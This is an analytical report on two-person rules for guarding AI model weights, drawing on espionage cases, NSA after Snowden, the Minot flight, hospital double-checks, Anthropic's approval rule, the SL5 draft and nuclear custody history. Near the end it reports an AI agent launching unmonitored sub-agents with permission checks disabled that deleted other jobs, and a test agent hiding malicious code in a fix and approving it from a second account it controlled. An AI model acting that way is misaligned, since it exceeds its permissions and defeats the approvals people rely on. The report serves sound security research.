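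If the colleague recognises a fraction *d* of dishonest requests, the operator's chance of getting one approved is 1 − *d*. If the command is unreadable, *d* is close to zero, however honest the colleague is. The approval still creates a record and a second person for investigators to question, and the colleague might refuse a request that arrives at three in the morning. This falls far short of TPI, which by definition requires both people to be able to detect a wrong step.

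An approver could meet that standard if the screen showed the model version, the registered unit receiving it, the owner of the encryption key and the person who requested the transfer. A system outside the operator's control would have to derive this description from the command itself, or the operator could describe one export and run another. The system would also have to run exactly the program that was approved and stop if anyone had changed it. The approver would still need to know which transfers were due, because a clear request to send a checkpoint to the wrong data centre looks much like a request to send it to the right one.

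## How well two-person rules have worked

There is more public evidence of two-person rules failing than succeeding, partly because thefts that the rules deter leave no trace. Some measurements come from hospitals, where researchers can count the mistakes that a second person misses.

### John Walker and Jerry Whitworth

John Walker and Jerry Whitworth were U.S. Navy communications specialists who sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* describes them as the main members of a spy ring that also included Walker's brother and son. Walker sold material from at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976, then relied on others who still had access, chiefly Whitworth. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *Jerry Whitworth is a zero at the bone. He believes in nothing* (2015), the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after he travelled to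 Maryland to leave 129 classified documents in a garbage bag for his Soviet handler.

Many keys at the time were printed cards or lists that showed an operator how to set up a cipher machine. A custodian left alone with one could copy it and put it back, and nothing would be missing at the next inventory.

In January 1968 North Korea captured the spy ship *Pueblo*, which exposed the KW-7, the code machine that US forces used most. The machine had limited use without its keys, but according to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Walker began supplying key cards to the Soviet Union that same month. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger later concluded that Walker's spying had helped the Soviets make significant gains in naval warfare (USNI News, 2014).

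Vetting did not stop Walker, who held a top secret cryptographic clearance. Major Laura Heath wrote a thesis on one of the systems he betrayed, a broadcast that carried orders to ships at sea. In the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asks why COMSEC was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone".

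The Navy then introduced two-person control of key material, according to *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013). A veteran who commented on an earlier post by Schneier (2005) remembered the change as a scheduling nightmare, because commands had to split their staff into two groups for the safe combinations.

The new rule would have made Walker's kind of spying much harder, because keys expire and he had to keep stealing new ones. If, for illustration, a partner had a 5% chance of noticing each theft, a spy who stole once a month would have a 54% chance of going unnoticed for a year and a 0.4% chance of going unnoticed for nine years. The same rule protects weights less, because a thief needs to succeed only once and would have a 95% chance of going unnoticed.

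Walker also recruited a friend, his brother and his son as spies. He never needed an accomplice at the same safe, but someone so good at recruiting might have found one.

### NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, a growing number of them contractors (Route Fifty, *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?*, 2013).

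Alexander's remedy was a two-person rule. According to news reports that Schneier quoted in July 2013, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. NSA had also locked its server rooms and required two people to enter. Alexander warned that the change would take time because there were about 15,000 sites to fix.

Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 security measures NSA had begun after the leak. The auditors found that NSA had carried out two effectively, two partially and three not effectively. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the two partially carried out. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms. They also found that NSA had no guidance on managing keys. The published audit, which FCW's *Watchdog*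 (2017) called heavily redacted, gives few other details about how the two-person rule worked.

A two-person door loses much of its purpose if the racks behind it are unlocked, because once both people are inside, one can reach a server while the other is looking at a different one. Locking the room also does not restrict an administrator who works over the network, so NSA needed the rule on accessing and moving information too.

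NSA had trouble counting the people it needed to control. It tracked administrators and other users with special access on a manual spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. It had also lost track of its data transfer agents, the people authorised to move files on removable media, because its list became corrupted in the months before the leak. NSA made all of them reapply in early 2014, said that the number of applications was a reduction, and then approved more agents over the following year. The equivalent group at an AI developer is the people allowed to copy weights onto removable drives, and pairing them is of little use if the developer doesn't know who they are.

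NSA replied that it had acted urgently, that no single measure could remove the threat, and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk. The auditors agreed that NSA couldn't eliminate insider risk, but objected that it had reported measures as complete when they were only partly in place.

### The Minot flight

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. The U.S. Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Six missiles travelled under each wing, attached to a mounting called a pylon.

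The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traced the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two pylons scheduled for the flight, but their daily work documents still listed the original. Nobody had prepared that pylon for the flight, and its missiles still had their warheads.

Four groups should have noticed the warheads. The crew that opened the storage facility didn't check the missiles properly, and the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew didn't follow their checking procedures. Major General Douglas Raaberg found in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that the navigator responsible for checking every missile had looked at only one, on the pylon without warheads. The convoy crew at Barksdale discovered the warheads by following the proper procedure.

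If each of the four groups had independently missed the warheads one time in ten, all four would have missed them only once in 10,000 flights. But their errors had common causes. The schedule was wrong for everyone, and each crew could assume that an earlier one had looked. Raaberg described a similar habit among the planning staff, who trusted each other but never verified what they were told.

The procedures had also eroded over the years. Crews were supposed to finish checking the storage facility, which should take about 45 minutes, before starting any other work, but they had begun to hook up the trailer during the check. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark pylons without warheads, but had come to use a single sheet of paper. Some of the other crews the Defense Science Board talked to did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.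 The Air Force had stopped requiring a signature and a serial-number check each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it still required both for long-range missile warheads. Inspectors had failed to detect the changes.

The Minot incident was an accident, but a thief could exploit the same weakness. If everyone who approves a transfer of weights relies on the same register, one false entry could mislead them all. At least one person would need to check the request against another source, such as a message from the organisation expecting the delivery.

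### Second checkers in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies that compared the two either did not define independent double-checking or did not examine how closely nurses followed it.

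A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. That claim is too strong, because a lack of good evidence for a benefit does not show that there is no benefit.

Some studies did find a modest benefit. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications after single-checking and 2.12 after double-checking, a 29% reduction. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. The effect would have been much larger if a second nurse had independently caught nine errors in ten.

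One likely reason is that people often do only part of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors and hazards, the median participant did one of the double-check's seven steps. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the most commonly performed step.

The second person may also simply agree with the first instead of checking. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse's answer can influence the second's. Both kinds may look the same in the records. The review's reasons for poor adherence include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Similar problems could arise in a data centre, particularly if an approver sees hundreds of legitimate requests for every bad one.

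The hospital studies could overstate or understate how well a second person protects against theft. A nurse who has misread a label wants a colleague to notice, whereas a thief tries to make a false request look routine and can wait for a tired or trusting partner. A second person may therefore catch a smaller share of thefts than of honest mistakes. However, a witness can also deter a thief. The hospital studies are useful evidence about attention, but they do not measure deterrence, because people cannot be deterred from mistakes they don't know they are making.

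### Sagan's argument about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards may reduce security, which *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later tested in a simulation. First, each new guard might be a traitor, and one traitor may be enough to defeat the whole force. Sagan compared this to adding engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely to lose all power but more likely to have an engine catch fire. Second, guards may put in less effort because they expect someone else to act, which psychologists call social shirking. Third, people who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

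The assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 fits the first reason. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how officials added security staff at her residence after death threats. Two of her guards, one of them a recent addition, killed her.

In the simulation, adding guards without adding the means to supervise them improved security at first, then reduced it. Social shirking wasted effort and made the traitor problem worse. Overcompensation left the system more vulnerable to a traitor but did not reduce security by itself. The model did not use data from real sites, so these results depend on its assumptions.

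Matthew Bunn, who studied nuclear security at Harvard, replied to Sagan the same year in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted that guards affect one another but noted that no public data showed how strongly. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. With that one change, the force was more effective than in Sagan's example, and its effectiveness never collapsed.

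The two models differ much less for a pair. If guards fail independently and a team fails only when every member does, adding a second guard raises effectiveness from 75% to 84% in Sagan's example and to 87% in Bunn's. A pair would do worse than a lone guard only if shirking cut each person's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%. That could happen if the second person signs without looking and the first relies on the signature.

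Bunn also argued that extra staff can help against traitors, because a small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

Sagan's worry about traitors applies most strongly when any one guard can do the damage alone. For AI weights, the danger grows as a developer adds custodians and shrinks as it requires more of them to agree to a copy, such as two instead of one.

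### The chance of two dishonest custodians

Suppose a developer has 20 custodians, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all 20 are honest is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance that at least one is corrupt. If any custodian can copy the weights alone, there is the same 18% chance that a corrupt custodian is able to do so.

If copying takes two people, it can be done corruptly only if at least two custodians are corrupt. The chance that exactly one of the 20 is corrupt is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 16.5%. Subtracting this from the 18.2% chance that at least one is corrupt leaves about 1.7%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of custodians. The 1% chance that any given custodian is corrupt is illustrative, not an estimate.

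| Custodians | Chance of at least one corrupt | Chance of at least two corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |

NSA had 1,000 administrators in 2013. In a group of that size, the chance that at least two people were corrupt would exceed 99.9%. The two-person rule would then depend on keeping them from finding each other and working together.

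For a particular pair, independence would cut the risk from 1% to 0.01%. Now suppose, again for illustration, that when the person doing the copying is corrupt, the partner goes along 20% of the time out of friendship, fear, inattention or a desire for money. The risk is then 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, which is a fifth of the risk with no partner but twenty times the risk under independence.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Some thieves would never try, because asking a colleague for help risks a refusal and a report to security. But a careful thief would approach only someone who seemed likely to agree.

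Insiders work together often enough that it is a poor assumption that they act independently. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of the crimes examined. Many of the other crimes may have needed only one person, so this figure is not the rate at which a partner agrees to take part. Bunn and Sagan also cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none thought this of a group of insiders.

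Changing partners regularly gives a dishonest custodian less time to win over an honest partner, but it also makes two dishonest custodians more likely to be paired at some point. If two of the 20 custodians are corrupt and managers pair everyone at random, the two have a 1 in 19 chance of being partners. If managers draw new pairs every week, the chance that the two will work together at least once in a year rises to about 94%, though they would still have to recognise each other as willing accomplices.

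A two-person rule can also fail when both people are honest. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. In Bunn and Sagan's account, the thieves kidnapped the managers' families and forced the men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of them with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Background checks would not have prevented this. Choosing the pair at random shortly before each export of weights would make such coercion harder, because the thieves would not know in advance whose families to threaten.

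## Two-person rules for weights at AI developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a second employee to approve access to its weights. As Anthropic describes the rule, the second employee does not have to stay and watch. The draft SL5 Standard also requires two people in the room.

### Anthropic's approval rule

Anthropic proposed the rule in July 2023, in a post called *Frontier Model Security*. Under the rule, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic called this multi-party authorization and wanted it to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, though it was still introducing the rule itself. It said that large technology companies already worked this way, that small labs could too, and that governments could make it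 a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

RAND's 2024 report recommended the same kind of approval at SL3 and above. It also suggested narrow software interfaces, which would give approvers fewer requests to judge because researchers who can do their work through an interface don't need to request the weights.

Anthropic's two-person rule for weights was in force by May 2025, when the company reported on its safeguards for ASL-3, the level in its safety policy for models that might significantly help someone build chemical or biological weapons. An employee who needed the weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. Permission expired automatically. Anthropic said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general.

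The same report excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security should stop. Anthropic defined them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition covers everyone allowed to use the approval system. Anthropic claims that the rule makes an intruder who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights, but not that it would stop a determined employee who is allowed to make requests.

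In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the rule also covered other sensitive resources, and that staff with privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour. It withheld part of the description for public safety. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, lists two-party approval among ten controls on weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule has an exception. The company acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect weights from sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

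*Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from Anthropic, nevertheless recommends a higher goal for the whole industry. As thezvi describes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, weight theft should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

Some of the work towards that goal is only planned. In October 2026 Anthropic set a target of broadly hardening its internal systems by July 2027, including improving physical security as it builds its own data centres. It also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and would use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

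| Date | What Anthropic described | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | No permanent access, and a coworker approves each temporary grant | Being introduced |
| May 2025 | Security key, justification, second approval and automatic expiry | In force |
| February 2026 | Approval by a second employee, and hourly log-in for privileged cloud accounts | In force, with some details redacted |
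| August 2026 | Two-party approval as one of ten controls | In force, with caveats on six of the ten redacted |
| October 2026 | Central records of AI development | Planned for January 2027 |
| October 2026 | Broad hardening of internal systems | Planned for July 2027 |

### What other developers have committed to

Anthropic's competitors may not follow the same practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies cover information security, but a company can promise to protect its weights without specifying how many people must approve read access.

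Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the limit on unilateral access as a research recommendation, not a statement of company practice. The draft SL5 Standard's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that being listed does not imply endorsement.

California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects weights. But a published framework can still leave out details an outsider would need to judge a two-person rule, as Anthropic's redactions show.

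### Dual authorization in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard (version 0.1, March 2026) gives the most detailed public rules for two-person control of weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers do not yet have to follow it, but it is designed to let them reach SL5 within six months of choosing to.

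The catalogue's control AC-3(2) requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands, chosen by each organisation, before a computer executes them. The SL5 draft tells AI developers to focus on operations involving "covered models" or the cryptographic keys that protect them. Covered models are those that pass a capability threshold, which the developer also sets. A developer could therefore formally comply while leaving out a valuable checkpoint or a command that restores back-ups.

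For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels. The other can apparently have a lower level. The second person might then not recognise a wrong command, as with the Army's "TPI-only" alternates.

The draft lets developers enforce the rule either by split knowledge, where each person holds part of a key, or by an approval workflow, where a second person approves the request. Each method has the same weakness as in the checkpoint export. With split knowledge, holders can't tell from their key part what it will unlock, and with a workflow, an administrator may be able to switch it off. A developer could combine the methods by having a custodian supply a key part only after reading the request.

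The draft also requires physical presence, which Anthropic's published rule does not mention. The draft places the whole protected network in hardened rooms called Red Zones. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and only people with the highest level may enter without an escort. Someone at that level must continuously escort everyone else, including outside repair staff, and log the visitor's actions. The draft does not specify whether the escort and the visitor count as the required pair. Requiring two escorts, as nuclear weapons sites do, is the safer reading because a lone escort can be distracted or bribed.

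Staffing a Red Zone around the clock would take 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. The rule could also apply to many people who don't handle weights. Red Zones include every place from which someone can use the protected network, and Thiergart and colleagues expect these to include offices in cities such as San Francisco. Read literally, the draft would require every researcher in those offices to have custodian-level clearance or an escort, which would undo much of the benefit of narrow interfaces.

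### The five sensitivity levels

The draft assigns every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. The obligations and checks increase with the level. A separate document gives the full definitions.

| Level | Obligations | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
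| SenL-2 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1, with deeper vetting |
| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Deeper vetting and closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also acknowledge the dual authorization rules and give notice of travel | Also interviews with the person and their references |
| SenL-5, weight custodians | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving | Interviews and intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |

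Employers would rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months. The difference is small, so the extra assurance for custodians has to come mainly from interviews and monitoring. A promotion to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring would also trigger a new check.

The disclosure form imitates the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. A company can ask the same questions but can check the answers only against sources lawfully open to private employers, so it may miss a candidate whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether it can ever be good enough for SL5. They give this as a reason for dual authorization, which should reduce the harm one badly vetted person can do. But poor vetting also weakens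 dual authorization, because a state that can get one recruit through the checks may be able to get two through.

Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft in June 2026. *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's later wording of the screening rule, gives developers two options. Under the first, a formal partnership, the government would investigate and clear staff under its own authority. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance but might require new laws. Under the second, companies could run the five-level scheme themselves. This wording ties vetting to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, the isolated areas where systems read weights directly. If the rule on entering rooms did the same, far fewer researchers would need the top level.

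Private companies in some other industries already vet people for access to sensitive technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how firms with export-controlled technology have used control plans for decades to manage foreign employees' access to it. The article recommends that AI labs adapt these plans instead of refusing to hire foreign researchers.

### One request for access

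Suppose an engineer at the developer needs to find out why a stored copy of the 5.6-terabyte model has failed an integrity check. Her request could go as follows:

1. She logs in with a security key on a company laptop. She names the copy, gives the number of the fault report and asks for an hour's access.
2. The approval system confirms that her job allows such a request and sends it to a custodian on duty, whom she did not choose.
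3. The custodian opens the fault report himself and confirms that the check failed. He approves a diagnostic program that can read the file but can send out only a short list of errors.
4. The system gives her account permission to run that program on that copy.
5. After an hour the permission expires, whether or not she has finished.
6. The next day, a reviewer who took no part compares the log with the request.

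The security key, justification, second approval and expiry match Anthropic's description of its own system. The other details are one way to fill in what that description leaves out.

The third step protects the weights more than the fifth. If the custodian had instead given her permission to read the file freely, she could have copied 3.6 terabytes in an hour at one gigabyte per second, and the whole model in about 93 minutes. At ten gigabytes per second, she could have copied it all in less than ten minutes. Expiry ends her permission but does nothing about a copy she has already made. Hourly log-ins cut short an intruder's use of a stolen session, but a dishonest employee can log in again.

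The sixth step depends on a log that neither the engineer nor the custodian can alter. NIST's catalogue has a control for this, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, which also requires two people to move or delete audit records. The reviewer also needs time to read the log. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic uses software to filter records of its internal AI agents' activity and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. If most staff work through narrow interfaces, requests for the weights themselves might be rare enough for someone to review every one. Even then, a review the next morning would be too late to retrieve stolen weights, though it could identify the thief.

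### Ways around the approval

In an emergency, a second person may be hard to find. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk where public safety might need an immediate response. If the model stops working at three in the morning and the custodian doesn't answer, the engineer on call will want a way to act alone. An emergency account could let one person stop the service or restart it from an approved copy, but not read or export the weights, since very few emergencies require taking a copy of the model out of the building. This is safer than an account that bypasses the approval, which many organisations would create, because a thief could cause a fault to use that account.

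An administrator of the approval system might add a false approver, lengthen an expiry time or grant access directly in the storage system, and the log might show only a routine change of settings. myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization* reproduces the relevant NIST control, which requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to chosen parts of a system. Both need enough expertise to tell whether a change is correct. The control would have to cover the approval software, the list of approvers, the storage permissions and the master accounts that can change any of these, because omitting one would leave a way to bypass the others.

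If the developer rents its storage, some of those master accounts belong to the cloud host. Anthropic says outside partners must have equivalent security, including approval controls for model deployments and code review by more than one person. These requirements restrain individual employees at the host, but not its management.

Routine requests can also turn the second approval into a formality, as has happened with the second nurse's check in some hospitals. Suppose custodians receive 50 requests a week, or 2,600 a year, and one of these is an attempted theft. If they query 2% of the honest requests, they will question about 52 of them and at most one theft, and will learn that queries waste time. Removing the routine requests, for instance by giving engineers a diagnostic tool that never releases the weights, would help more than extra training.

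Most reads of model weights involve no access request. Servers load the model when they start, and training software continually saves and reloads checkpoints. Anthropic proposed in 2023 that no person should have persistent access, but these programs need it. Anyone who can change such a program, or log in under its identity, can use its access without asking a custodian.

Two people therefore need to approve the program itself. Anthropic reported extra reviews for some code changes, cryptographic signatures on every change and named teams in charge of critical files. Thiergart and colleagues go further and allow only tested and signed code inside Weight Enclaves, where nobody may write and run programs interactively. Reviewers then do much the same job as the approver who must read an export command, except that one mistake can affect every later run of the program.

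An incident at Anthropic shows how automation can bypass such controls. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off and no monitoring. The company found out when one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks this agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents. There is no sign that the agents touched any weights. If they had been able to, an approval rule would not have stopped them, because they did not need anyone's permission to act.

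### Whether an AI agent can be the second person

The published rules seem to be written for two human approvers. Anthropic refers to approval by "a second employee", and AC-3(2) refers to two authorised individuals. NIST's control on system changes also makes the two individuals accountable for what they approve. None of these rules explicitly bans AI approvers. Thiergart and colleagues defer measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions of their draft.

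An AI approver could read every line of an export program, compare the request with the register of copies, and respond at any hour. It would not tire after 2,600 legitimate requests. Anthropic had taken a small step in this direction by May 2025, when it said it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files.

An AI agent with access to weights is also a possible insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff. It uses a US government definition of insider risk that covers unwitting harm as well as deliberate betrayal, so an agent tricked into approving a theft would count. Apollo Research's summary of the work, published under the same title, says that existing insider-risk programmes have yet to adapt. It recommends that the US government test models before using them in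 high-stakes roles, then keep evaluating and monitoring them. Those tests would be the nearest equivalent to vetting a custodian, and they are much newer than background checks.

An AI agent has already faked a second approval. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, according to ai.rud.is, the agent offered a public software project a bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. The case shows that a system which only counts approvals from different accounts can count one agent as two parties. It does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had given the models internet access and, in at least some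 runs, had removed the normal safeguards.

Using separate agents would not fully solve this. Two copies of the same model have the same training and may act on the same false instruction, so their errors could be as closely linked as those of the crews at Minot. Agents built on different companies' models would be more independent, but one administrator might still control the instructions and software of both.

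The evidence supports letting AI block a request but not supply either of the two approvals. An AI agent could examine each request first, explain the command in plain language and hold anything suspicious until a person reviewed it. An attacker who corrupted the agent would still need both human approvals. The agent would cause some false alarms and delays, but these matter less for exporting weights than for keeping a service running.

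If an AI agent requests weights and one employee approves, only one person has considered the request. The developer could treat the agent as a tool of the employee who started it and require approval from both that employee and an independent custodian. If no particular employee started the agent, two custodians would have to approve.

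## Nuclear custody divided between organisations

The two people in a two-person rule usually answer to one commander, who can order both to act. The United States has also divided control of nuclear weapons between organisations, first between a civilian agency and the armed forces, and later between itself and its allies. Dividing control between organisations is a closer model for stopping a developer or cloud host from copying weights on its management's orders.

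### Civilian custody of American bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had taken over the stockpile by January 1947. The armed forces had the aircraft to deliver the bombs, but only the President could order the AEC to hand any over. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is the now declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the US Department of Defense, one of the two parties to the dispute.

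Supporters of civilian custody wanted such destructive weapons held by civilians directly responsible to the President. Military leaders replied that a single command must control everything a force needs to fight, and that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled or repaired. The AEC's scientists thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military, but Truman refused.

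The AEC's legal hold on the bombs was much stronger than its physical one. At Site Baker, one of the storage sites, it had 11 staff alongside about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. The military also inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision, because the AEC had too few people to do it. The 11 civilians could not have stopped the military from taking the bombs. At least one AEC commissioner came to consider the agency's custody "an empty concept".

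### Bombs without cores

Early bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion without a removable core of nuclear material. In 1950 Truman let the military store bombs without their cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out on fast aircraft in a crisis.

This arrangement divided possession of the weapon itself. If the AEC withheld the cores, the overseas bombs were useless as nuclear weapons. The AEC could not use the cores either, since it had no bombers. A thief or hostile army that seized bombs from an overseas store would not have had a working nuclear weapon.

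The arrangement also meant that an overseas squadron had to wait for a flight from the United States before it could attack. In April 1951 Truman told the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, that he was giving the Air Force some complete bombs. Dean had found out about the military's request and called the White House, but Truman had already decided. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a government nuclear site, Truman feared that Chinese and Soviet forces were about to drive the United States out of Korea. The bombs reached Guam in late June.

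The AEC and the military both answered to the President, who could end the division of custody with an order, so nobody had to bypass the AEC by force or trickery. Splitting custody of weights between a developer and a cloud host has the same weakness if one government can compel both.

### How the AEC lost its remaining custody

President Eisenhower sent many more cores overseas from 1953. In 1955 he made an exception for the most powerful weapons, those with an explosive force above 600,000 tons of TNT. They could go to military bases and ships, but small detachments of AEC staff would keep custody of them there. Nobody could insert a core into one of these weapons unless an AEC custodian approved and was present.

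The detachments depended largely on military communications to receive their orders. The US Department of Defense records complaints that they prevented crews from loading complete weapons during a local alert, and that a civilian on a warship might reveal that the ship carried nuclear weapons.

A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in transferring weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to the military in an emergency. Eisenhower responded in April 1956 by making the transfer automatic. Once one of several senior military commanders declared a defence emergency, AEC custodians had to hand over every finished weapon without waiting for the President's specific approval. Under an agreement between the AEC and the Department of Defense, the custodian received a certificate naming whoever had declared the emergency and giving a code word. The military had to return the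 weapons promptly when the emergency ended. The code word helped the custodian check that the order was genuine, but the custodian had no say in whether there was an emergency, so the organisation that wanted the weapons could trigger their release.

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and during transport, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended this to every base that held the most powerful weapons. A base commander or ship's captain then held the weapons on the AEC's behalf while commanding the forces that would use them. The AEC still had legal custody, but a second person was no longer needed to give its consent.

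In 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of all the weapons at its bases and on its ships, by then about 82% of the stockpile. A year later the AEC and the military tightened the rule for the rest, so that only the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officers) or someone above them could order a transfer after a declaration of emergency. The AEC and the military jointly chose the code word, and each sent it to its own people, so a custodian could check the word in the order against the one the AEC had sent.

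The AEC made one more serious attempt to use its position in February 1961, when it held back weapons that Eisenhower had released four days before leaving office so that President Kennedy could review the decision. Kennedy did so and approved most of the plan in May. The AEC released a first batch, then asked him to clarify two phrases before it would release more. The delay of several months did limited harm to military readiness, partly because weapons production was far behind schedule, although the Pentagon considered the effect on its main nuclear war plan critical.

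By 1966 the AEC had custody of only about 1,800 weapons, some 6% of the stockpile, at eight military storage sites. The AEC itself proposed giving them up, which would remove 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. The President ordered the transfer in February 1967. Most of the earlier concessions had been made for speed, but by the end the AEC had so little control that keeping it no longer seemed worth the cost of the staff.

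### The two keys to the Thor missiles

In February 1958 Britain and the United States agreed to station 60 American Thor missiles in England. Each carried a 1.44-megaton warhead and could reach the western Soviet Union. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*, Royal Air Force (RAF) crews manned the missiles and US personnel maintained the warheads. The deployment began in August 1958 and ended by September 1963.

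A nuclear strike with a Thor missile required both a British and an American officer. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that the British officer's key started the launch sequence and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The US Department of Defense describes both keys as necessary for the launch itself. On either account, either officer could prevent a nuclear strike by refusing to turn their key. Orders reached the two officers through separate national chains of command, so neither country had to take the other's word that its government had agreed.

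The original plan also kept the warheads apart from the missiles, which gave the United States physical possession of the warheads as well as a key. But a Thor would take 57 hours to prepare if its warhead was at the American base at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, preparation would take 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a major Soviet attack, and officials concluded that a Thor without its warhead would be of little value.

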